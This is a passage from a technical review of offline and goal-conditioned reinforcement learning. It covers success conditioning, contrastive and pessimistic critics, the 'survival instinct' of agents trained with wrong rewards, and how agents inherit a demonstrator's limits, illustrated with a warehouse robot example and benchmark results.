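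However, success conditioning can also take large steps. It multiplies an action's probability by $Q^{\beta}/V^{\beta}$, which is at most $1/V^{\beta}$. At the fork this limit is 1.36, because the operator is already good at reaching the dock. With a demonstrator who succeeds in 1% of attempts, an action can become 100 times as likely. If a novice's only successes came from one risky maneuver, success conditioning would choose that maneuver every time. The method is conservative when the demonstrator usually succeeds or when the choice of action makes little difference.

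An engineer can detect when the method fails by barely changing the policy. The $\chi^2$ divergence can be computed without running the new policy, from the probabilities that the two policies assign to actions at states in the successful recordings. Russo leaves open how well this diagnostic works in large-scale training. His equalities assume exact success conditioning, and he gives one bound for imperfect imitation. If the imitation loss exceeds its minimum by $\Delta$, the success rate differs from that of $\pi_{+}$ by at most $\sqrt{M\Delta/2}$. The factor $M$ compares the states in successful recordings with those that the new policy visits. It equals 1 when actions have deterministic results, but it can be larger when results are random, because successful recordings include good luck that the new policy cannot reproduce.

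Russo also proves that exact success conditioning cannot lower the success rate, but only for the success criterion it conditions on. If we drop the discount and count any arrival as a success, B succeeds 90% of the time and the detour always does. Success conditioning then lowers the share of B from 5% to 4.5%, whereas with the discount it raised it. For such mismatches, Russo shows that the improvement on the true objective, relative to conditioning on that objective directly, is

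$$\sqrt{\tilde{\mathcal{I}}/\mathcal{I}}\times\text{the correlation between the two sets of advantages},$$

where $\tilde{\mathcal{I}}$ is the action-influence under the substitute criterion. With two routes that the criteria rank in opposite order, the correlation is −1. The ratio here is −1.10, so conditioning on discounted success loses slightly more than conditioning on plain arrival would gain.

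A stricter criterion can change the policy much more in one round. Suppose a curator keeps only the trips that reached the dock within two steps. B meets this standard nine times in ten and the detour never does, so one round of success conditioning sends the robot through B on every visit. Russo finds a similar danger in a simulated choice among 100 arms. Raising the return required for "success" helps at first, but at high thresholds the method selects arms with volatile payoffs and performance falls.

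### Improvement over an average

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) prove in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* that success conditioning can produce a policy worse than the one that collected the data, and that repeating it can make the policy worse each time. This is compatible with Russo's guarantee, which compares the new policy with the behavior policy for one success criterion. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues instead study an agent that pursued several goals and pooled its experience. They split the method into an averaging step, which merges the policies for all goals into one, and an improvement step, which weights the merged policy by $Q^{\beta}$. The averaging step causes the loss, and they too prove that the improvement step helps.

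For instance, suppose the left door in a corridor leads to the dock 80% of the time and the right door 40%, regardless of later choices. Robots heading for the dock take the left door on 90% of their visits and reach the dock on 76%. Robots heading for a loading bay make nine in ten of all visits to the corridor and take the left door on only 10% of theirs.

| Policy for reaching the dock | Takes the left door | Reaches the dock |
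|---|---|---|
| Robots that were heading for the dock | 90% | 76% |
| Average of all recordings | 18% | 47% |
| Success conditioning on the average | 31% | 52% |
| Greedy choice by $Q^{\beta}$ | 100% | 80% |

Success conditioning improves on the average policy, as both papers prove it must, but it is still far worse than the policy the dock-seeking robots already had.

A greedy actor avoids the loss in this example because the critic does not depend on how often the demonstrator takes an action. Averaging can still mislead the actor through $Q^{\beta}$ when the demonstrator follows through differently for different goals, as with the handle and rim grips. The objection is therefore strongest against success conditioning and contrastive methods with a heavily weighted cloning term.

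Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues found that the averaging lowered returns by about 13% in a two-goal example. In their small navigation task, where the agent pursued one goal nine times as often as the other, repeated success conditioning learned a nearly optimal policy for the common goal but not for the rare one. Averaging does little harm when different goals take the agent through different states, and it can reduce noise when the goals call for similar actions.

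Their remedy multiplies the original policy for the desired goal, rather than the average policy, by $Q^{\beta}$. In the door example, the resulting policy would take the left door on 95% of visits and succeed 78% of the time. They estimate $Q^{\beta}$ by dividing the success-conditioned policy by a policy cloned from all the data. This ratio is proportional to the exponentiated contrastive critic. On an existing set of goal-reaching tasks, the remedy improved median performance by only 3%. The median improvement was 149% when they skewed the recorded actions and 62% when they skewed the goals. They suggest that the original tasks may be accidentally easy because the data for those tasks are close to uniform.

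Russo remarks briefly that if several policies produced the recordings, the state may have to include the whole history. A policy that took a robot's earlier path into account could keep the two groups apart if that path showed whether the robot was heading for the dock or the bay, but not at a door where the history didn't show this.

### What the guarantee for contrastive critics requires

In their paper on contrastive reinforcement learning, Eysenbach and colleagues give a guarantee relative to the policy for the commanded goal, which is the comparison that matters here. They assume a finite number of states and actions, an ideal critic, and their filter on the training examples. With $g'$ as the commanded goal and $g$ as the goal actually reached, the filter discards a stretch of trajectory $\tau$ if

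$$\left|\frac{\pi(\tau\mid g')}{\pi(\tau\mid g)}-1\right|>\epsilon$$

If $J_g$ is the expected discounted reward for goal $g$, one round of contrastive reinforcement learning turns $\pi$ into a policy $\pi'$ that satisfies

$$J_g(\pi')\ge J_g(\pi)-\frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

for every goal that the agent might have to pursue. The filter ensures that the averaged value lies within $\epsilon$ of the value for the right goal, and a standard result on policy improvement with approximate values supplies the rest. The proof takes the first part from *Imitating Past Successes*, so the same analysis that identified the averaging problem also supports this guarantee.

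The bound is loose at the discounts people use. At $\gamma=0.99$ it permits a loss of $198\epsilon$, and since rewards sum to at most 1, it rules out no possible loss unless $\epsilon$ is below about 0.005. A filter that strict would discard most long stretches, because small differences compound. If the two goals change the probability of each action by 1% in the same direction, the ratio after 100 steps is $1.01^{100}\approx2.7$. The lemma offers an explanation of why contrastive reinforcement learning can improve a policy, but it doesn't guarantee improvement in any trained system because the practical method omits the filter.

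With fixed recordings, the lemma covers a single step. The agent chooses better actions according to $Q^{\beta}$, but the critic never learns what would follow if the agent kept doing so. The greedy robot still avoids A1, even though it would now complete the shortcut if it entered.

### Collecting new data and repeating the step

If the agent collects new data with its improved policy and refits the critic, it becomes the demonstrator, and small steps can add up to a large change. The values of B and the detour don't depend on the robot's choice at the fork, so each round of success conditioning multiplies the odds of B by 10/9. The exponent $k$ in the earlier table is therefore also the number of rounds. After 30 rounds the robot enters B on 55% of visits, and after 100 rounds it almost always does. Russo shows that, in the limit where the agent collects new data after every small update,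 success conditioning follows the same direction as REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm.

Repeating success conditioning also changes the follow-through, which removes both the misleading and the protective parts of the demonstrator's influence. If the operator initially chooses evenly between the detour and A1, the first round reduces A1's share to 18%, because of its low behavior value, but also teaches the robot to finish the shortcut. In the next round A1 is worth 0.9, and its share begins to rise, passing half in round 9. With the dangerous gap A2, the first round likewise cuts the share to 18% and teaches the robot never to back out. A2 then has the same value and crash risk as B, so the operator's caution protects the robot only temporarily, and A2's share passes half in round 16.

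A greedy robot, by contrast, takes the detour after the first round and collects no further data from either gap, so it neither discovers that A1 has become the better route nor enters A2. Random exploration can change this, but the operator's old trips slow the process because the critic averages their follow-through with the robot's as long as they remain in the replay buffer. The robot's own trips must make up more than 77% of all recorded entries into A1 before the critic scores A1 above the detour, and more than 88% for A2.

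It is less clear how much repetition improves the policy in general. Eysenbach and colleagues state in *Imitating Past Successes* that alternating between success conditioning and new data collection reaches the optimal policy when there is a single goal and updates are exact. Russo treats convergence as an open question, since the method does not force exploration and could stall on a poor policy. At a minimum, the behavior policy must give the best actions some probability, because the update multiplies existing probabilities and cannot raise one from zero.

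Liu and colleagues collected data for a single hard goal, which avoids averaging over goals. Their agent had higher success rates on all four of their tasks than a version that collected data for a range of easy, medium and hard goals chosen by people. This fits the averaging argument, but the absence of averaging can't be the whole explanation, because collecting data for a single goal was no longer effective when they replaced the inner product of two representations with one network that takes state, action and goal together. They also found that the actor did worse if it trained only on the goal used for data collection, so their best agent collected data for one goal and trained the actor on many.

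## Evidence that staying close to the data protects an agent

The argument that demonstrator dependence is a safeguard has three premises:

1. Behavior values give no credit to plans that nobody has tried.
2. A penalty for departing from the recordings keeps the policy on actions that the demonstrator took.
3. What the demonstrator did was mostly safe.

Most of the evidence comes from offline reinforcement learning with non-contrastive critics. It suggests that the penalty for straying from the data provides much of the protection, and that behavior values alone provide fairly little.

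### Do the estimates err on the low side?

For a recorded action, the premise about untested plans holds almost by definition, because an ideal critic's estimate reflects only what followed when the demonstrator took that action. If the new policy is better than the behavior policy, the behavior values should therefore underestimate what it achieves, and this can be measured. For example, the success-conditioned robot that learned to finish shortcut A1 gained more than the behavior values predicted.

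*A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues, 2023) compares one-step improvement with conservative Q-learning (CQL) on four datasets from D4RL, a benchmark of simulated control tasks. CQL is a popular method that re-estimates values for each new policy and also pushes down the values of actions outside the data. In theory, this pessimism guarantees that CQL underestimates the returns of its policy. In the experiment, the one-step values underestimated the actual returns on all four datasets, while the CQL values overestimated them on two. The paper suggests that CQL may overestimate because the penalties that work well in practice are too weak for the guarantee to hold, or because the guarantee holds only once training has converged.

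This test is small, with five training runs per dataset. Both methods also used the lower of two critics' estimates, which reduces predictions for reasons unrelated to the demonstrator. But that can't be the whole explanation, because CQL did this too and still overestimated twice.

Low estimates do not guarantee safe choices, because subtracting the same amount from every action's estimate leaves the ranking unchanged. The estimates are also low only if the learner can do at least as well as the demonstrator after taking the action. In the lava corridor of Huang and colleagues, the demonstrator had tried the short route hundreds of times, but that route was worth only about half as much to a learner that could not sense the wind.

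The premise can fail outright for actions missing from the recordings. Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues gave several agents a single recorded path to a goal in a five-by-five grid. The agent without a penalty overestimated the value of moves missing from the recording and took them, while agents with a penalty on either the policy or the critic followed the recorded path. The unpenalized agent's critic learned by classification and was not contrastive, but a contrastive critic leaves the scores of unrecorded actions just as unconstrained.

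### A cautious policy and a pessimistic critic

The two penalties in the grid experiment look quite different. One constrains the policy without changing the critic, as in one-step improvement with a KL term. The solution to that one-step problem is the success-conditioned policy from the previous section.

The other penalty acts on the critic in a multi-step method, which keeps re-estimating values as the policy changes. If $r$ is the reward, each update moves the critic toward the target

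$$y(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',\,a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big],$$

in which the learned policy $\pi$, rather than $\beta$, chooses the next action. The version that Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues analyze fits the critic with a cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification, and adds the term

$$\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\log(Q+1)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta}[\log(Q+1)]\Big).$$

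Minimizing this term lowers the values of actions that the learned policy favors and raises the values of recorded ones. Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the pessimism, not the weight of a cloning term. The actor then maximizes $\log Q$ with no penalty in its own objective.

Their Lemma 4.2 gives the critic's limit when $\lambda=1$:

$$Q^{\pi}_{r}(s,a)=Q^{\beta}(s,a)\,\frac{\beta(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}$$

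A multi-step method aimed at the value of $\pi$ thus ends up with the value of $\beta$, times a ratio. The proof is short. At $\lambda=1$ the loss becomes a weighted classification problem with positive actions from $\beta$ and negative actions from $\pi$, and its best solution at each update is $Q=y\,\beta/\pi$. Now define $\tilde Q=Q\,\pi/\beta$ and substitute it into the target. The average over $\pi$ of $\tilde Q\,\beta/\pi$ equals the average over $\beta$ of $\tilde Q$, so

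$$\tilde Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',\,a'\sim\beta}\big[\tilde Q(s',a')\big].$$

This is the equation that defines $Q^{\beta}$. Taking the logarithm of the lemma and averaging over $\pi$ gives Theorem 4.3:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\log Q^{\pi}_{r}\big]=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\log Q^{\beta}+\log\beta-\log\pi\big]$$

The last two terms on the right average to the negative KL divergence, so the right-hand side is the one-step objective and both methods have the same best policy.

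In the fork from the earlier sections, the operator enters the narrow gap B on 5% of visits, and the behavior values are 0.81 for B and 0.729 for the detour. Suppose the robot enters B half the time. The pessimistic critic scores B at $0.81\times0.05/0.5=0.081$ and the detour at $0.729\times0.95/0.5=1.385$, so the actor shifts toward the detour. If it shifts too far, the ratio $\beta/\pi$ for B becomes very large and the actor shifts back toward B. The two scores balance at 0.733 when the robot enters B on 5.5% of visits, the same rate as under success conditioning. Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues found that simply alternating between actor and critic updates does not settle, and they had to train the critic against a moving average of the policy.

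#### How far the equivalence reaches

This result supports the safeguard argument, because behavior values with a KL term can make an agent as cautious as a more elaborate pessimistic method can. But it also limits what pessimism can do. At $\lambda=1$ the ratio cancels during the backup, so even a multi-step critic does not pass a penalty at a later state back to earlier ones. The value at the fork still reflects only how the operator acted afterward. The paper includes a gridworld in which one-step improvement and strongly regularized CQL make the same mistakes for this reason.

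The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, positive rewards, exact updates, a critic that has reached equilibrium, and a policy that uses only recorded actions. If outcomes are random and the program estimates each target from a single sampled next state, the resulting values are too low. Most practical methods also use squared error instead of cross-entropy. An appendix extends the result to weaker penalties by mixing the learned and behavior policies.

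In small grids that met the assumptions, the two methods gave nearly identical action probabilities, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.999. The match was looser for standard algorithms. CQL resembled one-step improvement most at a coefficient of about 10 and less at lower or higher values. On the D4RL datasets, CQL's actions moved closer to the recorded ones during training, although on one dataset the gap later widened. A direct penalty on the policy gave a squared error about one-third as large. Pessimism seems to keep a policy near the data, but less closely than an explicit penalty does.

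The goal-conditioned version of the theorem concerns C-learning, the relative of contrastive learning that estimates the value of a policy pursuing a given goal. With pessimism added, its critic converges to

$$Q^{\pi}_{r}(s,a,g)=Q^{\beta}(s,a,g)\,\frac{\beta(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s,g)}.$$

The $\beta$ in this formula is the average over all demonstrators in the data, whatever their goals. A robot heading for the dock may therefore take an action that only robots heading for the loading bay took. Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues present this as useful flexibility, but it can also make the agent less safe, because an action that was harmless for one purpose may be harmful for another.

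### Familiar actions, unfamiliar states

Even a perfect KL penalty restrains only the actions a policy chooses, and a robot may execute a different action if a motor slips or someone bumps into it. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) compared three offline methods with three online ones on simulated legged robots, disturbing the actions at test time. Under random disturbances, the offline policies did about as well as the online ones, and sometimes better. Under adversarial disturbances they did worse, and on the four-legged Ant their average reward fell below zero.

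The weakness appeared across methods and kinds of policy, so the paper attributes it mainly to offline training itself. A plausible explanation is that a disturbed robot ends up in states that the recordings don't cover, where it has never learned to recover. The experiment didn't measure this directly.

A robot can also reach states the data doesn't cover even when nothing disturbs it. Suppose a supervisor halts the recording whenever the operator is about to hit a shelf. The data then includes the action just before the halt but nothing after it. A policy that copies recorded actions can take that action and end up in a state where the data gives no guidance. Avoiding this requires looking further ahead than the next action, which improved results in the most striking experiments on whether staying close to the data protects an agent.

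### Good behavior from the wrong reward

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on recordings in which they had replaced the true reward at each step with its negative, zero, or a random number between 0 and 1. If an agent still behaved well, the reward could not be the reason.

They tested five offline algorithms. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic, meaning they optimize a lower bound on performance. CQL and IQL are popular with practitioners, and the Decision Transformer predicts actions from past sequences and a desired return. The tests covered 15 D4RL datasets of simulated walking and running and 15 robot manipulation tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. These tests and a separate set of safety tests required training about 16,000 agents.

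The table gives results for the hopper, a one-legged robot that should move forward without falling. The first number is the score under the true reward, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. The number in parentheses is the average episode length in steps, with a maximum of 1,000.

| Dataset and algorithm | Recorded behavior | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
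| Random data, ATAC | 1.2 (22) | 5.6 (79) | 22.6 (714) | 18.4 (553) | 30.5 (959) |
| Medium data, ATAC | 44.3 (457) | 84.8 (808) | 94.0 (1,000) | 92.3 (999) | 91.5 (998) |
| Medium-replay data, ATAC | 15.0 (197) | 101.5 (1,000) | 65.7 (905) | 77.2 (909) | 48.1 (910) |
| Medium-replay data, PSPI | 15.0 (197) | 101.4 (1,000) | 32.4 (1,000) | 46.9 (996) | 31.0 (1,000) |

Imitation can't explain two results from agents trained with a negated reward. On the medium data, ATAC with a negated reward scored twice as high as the recorded behavior and higher than ATAC with the true reward. Plain behavior cloning on the same data scored 53.3. On the random data, the agent with a negated reward stayed upright for 959 steps, more than 40 times as long as the policy that produced the recordings.

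The results were weaker on the medium-replay data, which come from several policies of different skill. PSPI with a zero reward never fell, but it scored less than a third of what it scored with the true reward, since a hopper can stay upright without moving forward.

The effect also varied by algorithm. On the medium data for a two-legged walker, CQL's score dropped from 81.4 with the true reward to 2.0 with a zero reward, and its robot fell after 105 steps on average, against 840 for the recorded behavior. The wrong reward may not explain this drop, because Li and colleagues had also removed the recorded falls from the datasets with wrong rewards. When they removed the falls but kept the true reward, CQL still scored only 2.1. ATAC and PSPI were much less affected by removing the falls.

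### Why survival can look like competence

A small gridworld shows the mechanism in a task where the agent should reach a key, worth $+1$, and avoid lava, worth $-1$. Recordings stopped early if the agent touched lava and otherwise ran to the end of the episode. The agent could stay at the key indefinitely, so the longest recordings were those that ended there. Li and colleagues trained a pessimistic algorithm that starts from very low values and subtracts a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$, where $n(s,a)$ is the number of times a state-action pair appears in the data. The algorithm learned the same policy with all three wrong rewards and solved the task each time, whereas behavior cloning failed.

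The algorithm treated a recording that stopped early as if the worst possible future followed. The agent avoided that future by staying where the recordings continued, and those recordings led to the key. Negating the reward need not change this. Suppose every recorded step has a reward of $-1$ and the discount is 0.99, so surviving forever is worth $-100$. If the algorithm values the unrecorded future at $-200$, surviving is still better.

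Li and colleagues call this tendency a "survival instinct". They prove that sufficiently pessimistic algorithms approximately solve a constrained problem, even though nobody wrote the constraint down. If $\mu$ is the distribution of states and actions in the data and $\tilde r$ the possibly wrong reward, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\;V^{\pi}_{\tilde r}\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^{\pi}_{c_\mu}\le 0,\qquad c_\mu(s,a)=\mathbb{1}[\mu(s,a)=0].$$

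Here $V^{\pi}_{\tilde r}$ is the policy's expected discounted reward, and $V^{\pi}_{c_\mu}$ is its expected discounted cost, with a cost of 1 for every unrecorded state-action pair. The constraint therefore applies to the whole future path. It would rule out the action just before the supervisor's halt, whereas behavior cloning would copy that action.

Staying in the data leads to good performance only if the data have what the paper calls a positive bias. Let $\Pi_{\tilde r}(\delta)$ be the policies that come within $\delta$ of solving the constrained problem. The data are $1/\epsilon$-positively biased for a class of rewards $\tilde{\mathcal R}$ if, for every $\delta\ge0$,

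$$\max_{\tilde r\in\tilde{\mathcal R}}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi_{\tilde r}(\delta)}\big(V^{\pi^*}_{r}-V^{\pi}_{r}\big)\le\epsilon+O(\delta),$$

where $r$ is the true reward and $\pi^*$ the best policy for it. In words, take the worst policy that any of these rewards could produce while staying in the data, and ask how much true reward it gives up. If all the warehouse recordings follow the detour to the dock and remain there, even the worst surviving policy reaches the dock, and $\epsilon$ is zero. Add recordings of an operator circling in the main aisle, and a robot with the wrong reward can survive by circling.

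Data from an optimal policy have this bias, and so do data in which longer recordings come closer to the best return. Most of the hopper and walker datasets are of the second kind, because a fall ends the episode. Episodes of the half-cheetah, a running robot, last 1,000 steps however badly it runs. With wrong rewards, agents trained on its non-expert data mostly did no better than the recorded behavior or behavior cloning. Even heavily pessimistic algorithms needed a good reward in that setting.

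The agents also got information about the task from sources other than the reward. In Meta-World, ATAC and PSPI with wrong rewards generally matched or beat behavior cloning on goals absent from the data. But the experimenters had modified the tasks so that success ended the episode with a terminal flag, while failures timed out after 500 steps. The algorithms treat a terminal flag as a state that lasts forever, and the experimenters note that without these flags the data would not in general be positively biased. They also tuned each algorithm's pessimism for each dataset and reward by choosing the setting with the best true performance, which an engineer who lacks the true reward could not do.

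### How safe are the data?

Li and colleagues make the premise that the demonstrator mostly acted safely more precise. They prove that if the data cover only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within them, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm will, with high probability, visit only safe states. The demonstrators need not have acted safely, because an engineer can filter unsafe states out of the data afterward.

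To test this, they took 16 datasets from an offline version of Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark that assigns costs to unsafe events, and deleted every transition with a cost. They then ran ATAC and PSPI unmodified. ATAC met the benchmark's safety limit on nine tasks and PSPI on six. With the full data, the best specialized safety algorithm for each task met it on seven, so this is a good result for such a crude filter. On the circle tasks, however, both ATAC and PSPI exceeded the limit by a factor of two to six, despite training on no costly transitions. The specialized algorithms also struggled there, so these tasks may just be hard to learn safely.

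The filter has another weakness when results are random. Deleting the crashes from shortcut B again leaves only successes on record, so nothing in the data would lead even a pessimistic algorithm to avoid the gap. The proof assumes that recorded outcomes follow the real odds, and deleting some of them breaks that assumption. The filter is more reliable when danger follows predictably from the state and action, because deleting a bad outcome then removes the action as well.

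Suppose the engineer instead keeps the step into the crash but nothing after it. The wreck is then a state with no recorded actions, so a pessimistic critic gives it a low value. This low value works like the explicit crash penalty that could make the detour the better route in the earlier example. But if the recordings also show the wrecked robot lying in the gap, the data covers the wreck and the penalty disappears. This is why Li and colleagues removed the falls from their locomotion data. If the falls had been marked as endings, an agent could have stayed within the data by falling over.

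The constraint allows any action that occurs in the data, even if the operator takes it rarely, such as entering B once in a thousand visits. A KL penalty is stricter because it also penalizes large increases in how often the agent takes a rare action. The paper makes a related point that imitation can still learn well from experts who occasionally do something very bad, but their data have no positive bias, since a badly chosen reward could train an agent to do the bad thing every time.

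Li and colleagues also warn that in practice the data bias "might be negatively correlated with a user's intention", in which case even the right reward would not produce the right behavior. If every operator always drives through the narrow gap, the data contain no other route, and a heavily pessimistic robot will use the gap no matter how large the penalty for crashes. They raise the same concern about social biases in recorded decisions, which relabeling the rewards would not easily correct. Their proofs also do not account for how hard it may be to find a surviving policy, and their experiments did not include learning from images.

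### What a contrastive critic inherits

None of these experiments used a plain contrastive critic, so their results carry over only if a contrastive system shares the ingredient that produced the protection. In the survival experiments, that ingredient was pessimism about unrecorded futures. A contrastive critic has no such term and assigns no floor value to the unknown. When a crash ends a recording early, the goal doesn't appear among the later states, and the critic scores the crash like any other failure to reach the goal. Pairing this critic with a greedy actor doesn't give the kind of protection that Li and colleagues found.

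Adding a KL term or using success conditioning changes this. In the ideal case, the policy is then the one in Theorem 4.3, which is as cautious as a pessimistic critic of strength 1. This caution applies to the choice of action at each state. It does not include the longer foresight that kept the hopper upright, because the theorem assumes that episodes never end and does not cover recordings that stop early. The behavior-cloning term in common offline contrastive methods is only loosely related to the KL term.

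One could also make the contrastive critic itself pessimistic. Ordinary training takes its negative examples from recorded state-action pairs, which is why the demonstrator's action frequencies cancel. If the negative actions came from the learned policy instead, as in the pessimistic version of C-learning, the same counting would give

$$\exp f^{*}(s,a,g)=\frac{\beta(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s,g)}\cdot\frac{Q^{\beta}(s,a,g)}{p(g)}.$$

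The critic would then score an action lower to the extent that the robot takes it more often than the demonstrators did. This formula extrapolates from the C-learning proof to a critic trained on recorded futures, and it relies on the proof's idealizations. It would restore the demonstrator's reluctance to enter the narrow gap, but the formula still contains $Q^{\beta}$, so the robot would still undervalue the harmless shortcut that its operator kept abandoning.

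## Evidence that the demonstrator's limits are carried into the agent

A robot inherits one of its operator's limits if it avoids a harmless shortcut because the operator kept abandoning the route. Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues built a gridworld in which a trained agent makes this kind of mistake. One cell gives a reward of +1, and a neighboring cell gives −10. The demonstrator chooses at random among five actions (moving in one of four directions or staying put), and the data consist of ten recordings of 100 steps each. After one-step improvement on these recordings, the agent moves away from the +1 cell in three places where the best policy moves toward it.

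### Caution that suits only a clumsy agent

It makes sense for the random demonstrator to walk away from the +1 cell. Each step it takes from there has a one-in-five chance of landing in the −10 cell. Its average reward on that step is between −1.4 and −1.8, depending on how many of its other moves hit a wall and leave it in place. Even after discounting at 0.95, this loss outweighs the +1. A competent agent could stay in the +1 cell forever, which is worth $1/(1-0.95)=20$.

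How steady must an agent be before the caution becomes a mistake? Suppose it tries to stay in the +1 cell and slips into the −10 cell with probability $\varepsilon$. Its expected reward on the next step is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\cdot 1-\varepsilon\cdot 10=1-11\varepsilon,$$

which is positive if it slips less than once in 11 steps. A robot with worse motors than that should keep away, and a steadier one should go in. The behavior value gives both robots the same advice, because it contains the demonstrator's clumsiness instead of theirs.

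The penalty for departing from the demonstrator can't explain the mistake, because a uniformly random demonstrator favors no action and so the penalty doesn't either. The recordings also contained enough information for a better policy. With a pessimism coefficient of 10, CQL took the same wrong turns, but at 0.1 it behaved like ordinary Q-learning and headed for the reward.

Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues repeated the comparison in 100 gridworlds with the two special cells in random places. In the states where CQL chose a suboptimal action, they checked whether one-step improvement chose the same one. In the vast majority of gridworlds, the two methods agreed much more often than the 20% expected by chance. This shows that the two methods tend to make the same mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often either method makes them.

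An agent can inherit the demonstrator's limits even where nothing is dangerous. In another gridworld, the goal cell gives +3.5 per step, the cells on the direct path to it give +1, and all others give +2. Staying in the goal is worth 70 and staying in an ordinary cell is worth 40, but a random demonstrator soon wanders out of the goal, so the values of its policy understate the difference. One-step improvement earned less than an unregularized agent. The penalty probably caused part of this shortfall, since it keeps the agent's behavior close to random.

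Neither gridworld used a contrastive critic. In the −10/+1 example, the critic learned from rewards through SARSA updates, which estimate a value using the action the demonstrator took next. A contrastive critic is not trained on rewards, so it would not learn from the −10 penalty. If the +1 cell is the goal, an ideal contrastive critic always gives the highest score to stepping into it from an adjacent cell, however badly the demonstrator behaves afterward. It would repeat the SARSA critic's mistake only if the demonstrator's blunder kept it from reaching the goal, for example if the −10 cell were an inescapable pit beside the best route.

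### The same tasks with noisier recordings

One can test how much a contrastive agent inherits from its demonstrator by changing the demonstrator and keeping the task the same. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) provides two kinds of recordings for its simulated robot arm. In the "play" recordings, a scripted operator carries out a plan without correcting it, and the noise in successive movements is correlated. In the "noisy" recordings, the operator reacts to the current state at every step, but with larger noise that is independent between steps. The noisy recordings look less natural and cover more states.

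In the puzzle tasks, the arm presses buttons on a grid. Each press changes the color of that button and its neighbors, and the agent must produce a given pattern. The operator presses buttons competently but in arbitrary order, so it has no strategy for solving the puzzle.

The table gives success rates in percent, with play data before the arrow and noisy data after it. Korniak and colleagues trained the agents in the first two columns, one with an ordinary contrastive critic and one with a critic that scores three consecutive actions together. The last two columns come from Park and colleagues. GCIQL is a goal-conditioned form of Q-learning designed to estimate optimal values.

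| Task | Contrastive, one action | Contrastive, three actions | Benchmark's own contrastive agent | GCIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle, 3×3 | 28 → 35 | 21 → 56 | 3 → 30 | 95 → 94 |
| Puzzle, 4×4 | 58 → 1 | 62 → 42 | 0 → 0 | 26 → 29 |
| Puzzle, 4×5 | 18 → 4 | 19 → 16 | 1 → 3 | 14 → 19 |
| Puzzle, 4×6 | 16 → 4 | 15 → 15 | 4 → 6 | 12 → 18 |
| One cube | 74 → 86 | 81 → 74 | 19 → 38 | 68 → 99 |
| Two cubes | 29 → 10 | 25 → 25 | 10 → 2 | 40 → 23 |
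| Scene with drawer and window | 33 → 17 | 54 → 30 | 19 → 1 | 51 → 26 |

With noisier recordings, the ordinary contrastive agent almost stops solving the 4×4 puzzle, while GCIQL improves slightly. This looks like a clear case of an inherited limit, and the two larger puzzles show the same pattern. But on the single-cube task both methods improve with noisier recordings, and on the scene task both lose about half their success. Noisy recordings can evidently help or hurt an agent for reasons unrelated to which policy's value its critic estimates.

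The columns also differ in more than the critic, so we can't tell how much of the contrast with GCIQL comes from the critics. Korniak and colleagues extracted a policy from both of their critics using flow Q-learning, which balances the critic's score against imitation of the recorded actions. They tried three settings of that balance for each dataset and kept the best. They copied GCIQL's results from the benchmark instead of rerunning it. The benchmark's own contrastive agent scores 0 on the 4×4 puzzle with either kind of recording, so the fall from 58% to 1% appears in only one implementation.

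Korniak and colleagues also lowered the discount factor from the usual 0.99 to 0.95, which improved results on all four datasets where they compared the two. The lower value cuts the critic's average look-ahead from 100 steps to 20, so the score depends less on what the operator did later. This would help if the operator followed through poorly, but also if distant outcomes were harder to estimate.

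### Weak signals and misleading ones

Noise in the demonstrator's later moves can shrink the differences between the critic's scores without reversing any ranking. Suppose the arm makes 21 small moves and reaches a button if most of them go toward it. The demonstrator is so noisy that each move is equally likely to go toward the button or away. The arm then reaches the button 59% of the time after a first move toward it, and 41% of the time after a first move away. The critic should still prefer a first move toward the button, but a trained network has to detect a small difference, and the actor has to learn from it.

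If the critic instead scores three moves at once, three moves toward the button lead to success 76% of the time, and three moves away do so 24% of the time. The gap grows from 18 to 52 percentage points, although the operator is as noisy as before.

Korniak and colleagues explain their results in a similar way. Conditioning on three actions raised success on the noisy 4×4 puzzle from 1% to 42%, and the average over the four noisy puzzles from 9% to 34%. The average over the play puzzles hardly changed. On the single-cube task with extra noise, they tested how well a critic could pick the true future state from a batch of candidates. Adding one action to the critic's input improved its accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points over a critic that saw only the state, and adding a sequence of 30 actions improved it by about 9.5.

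This suggests that much of the loss on the noisy 4×4 puzzle occurred because a single noisy action carries little information about the future. An agent with such a weak signal can learn from the same demonstrations if its critic uses them better, whereas an agent that had learned to prefer the wrong buttons would need different ones.

A longer action sequence also reduces demonstrator dependence, however. An ordinary critic's probability of success is an average over what the operator did next:

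$$p^{\beta}(g\mid s,a_1)=\mathbb{E}_{a_2,a_3}\big[p^{\beta}(g\mid s,a_1,a_2,a_3)\big]$$

A three-action critic fixes $a_2$ and $a_3$ instead of averaging over them, so the operator's habits affect its estimates only from the fourth action onward. The gain therefore comes from both better information and two fewer steps of the operator's follow-through.

Korniak and colleagues tried to isolate how giving a critic several actions as input affects its representations. They trained a critic that takes one action as input to reproduce the scores of a critic that takes five, then extracted a policy that chose one action at a time. On three noisy datasets, this policy outperformed the standard contrastive agent for most of training, with relative gains of about 30% to 100%. They attribute the gain to better representations, since the policy neither plans nor executes several actions together.

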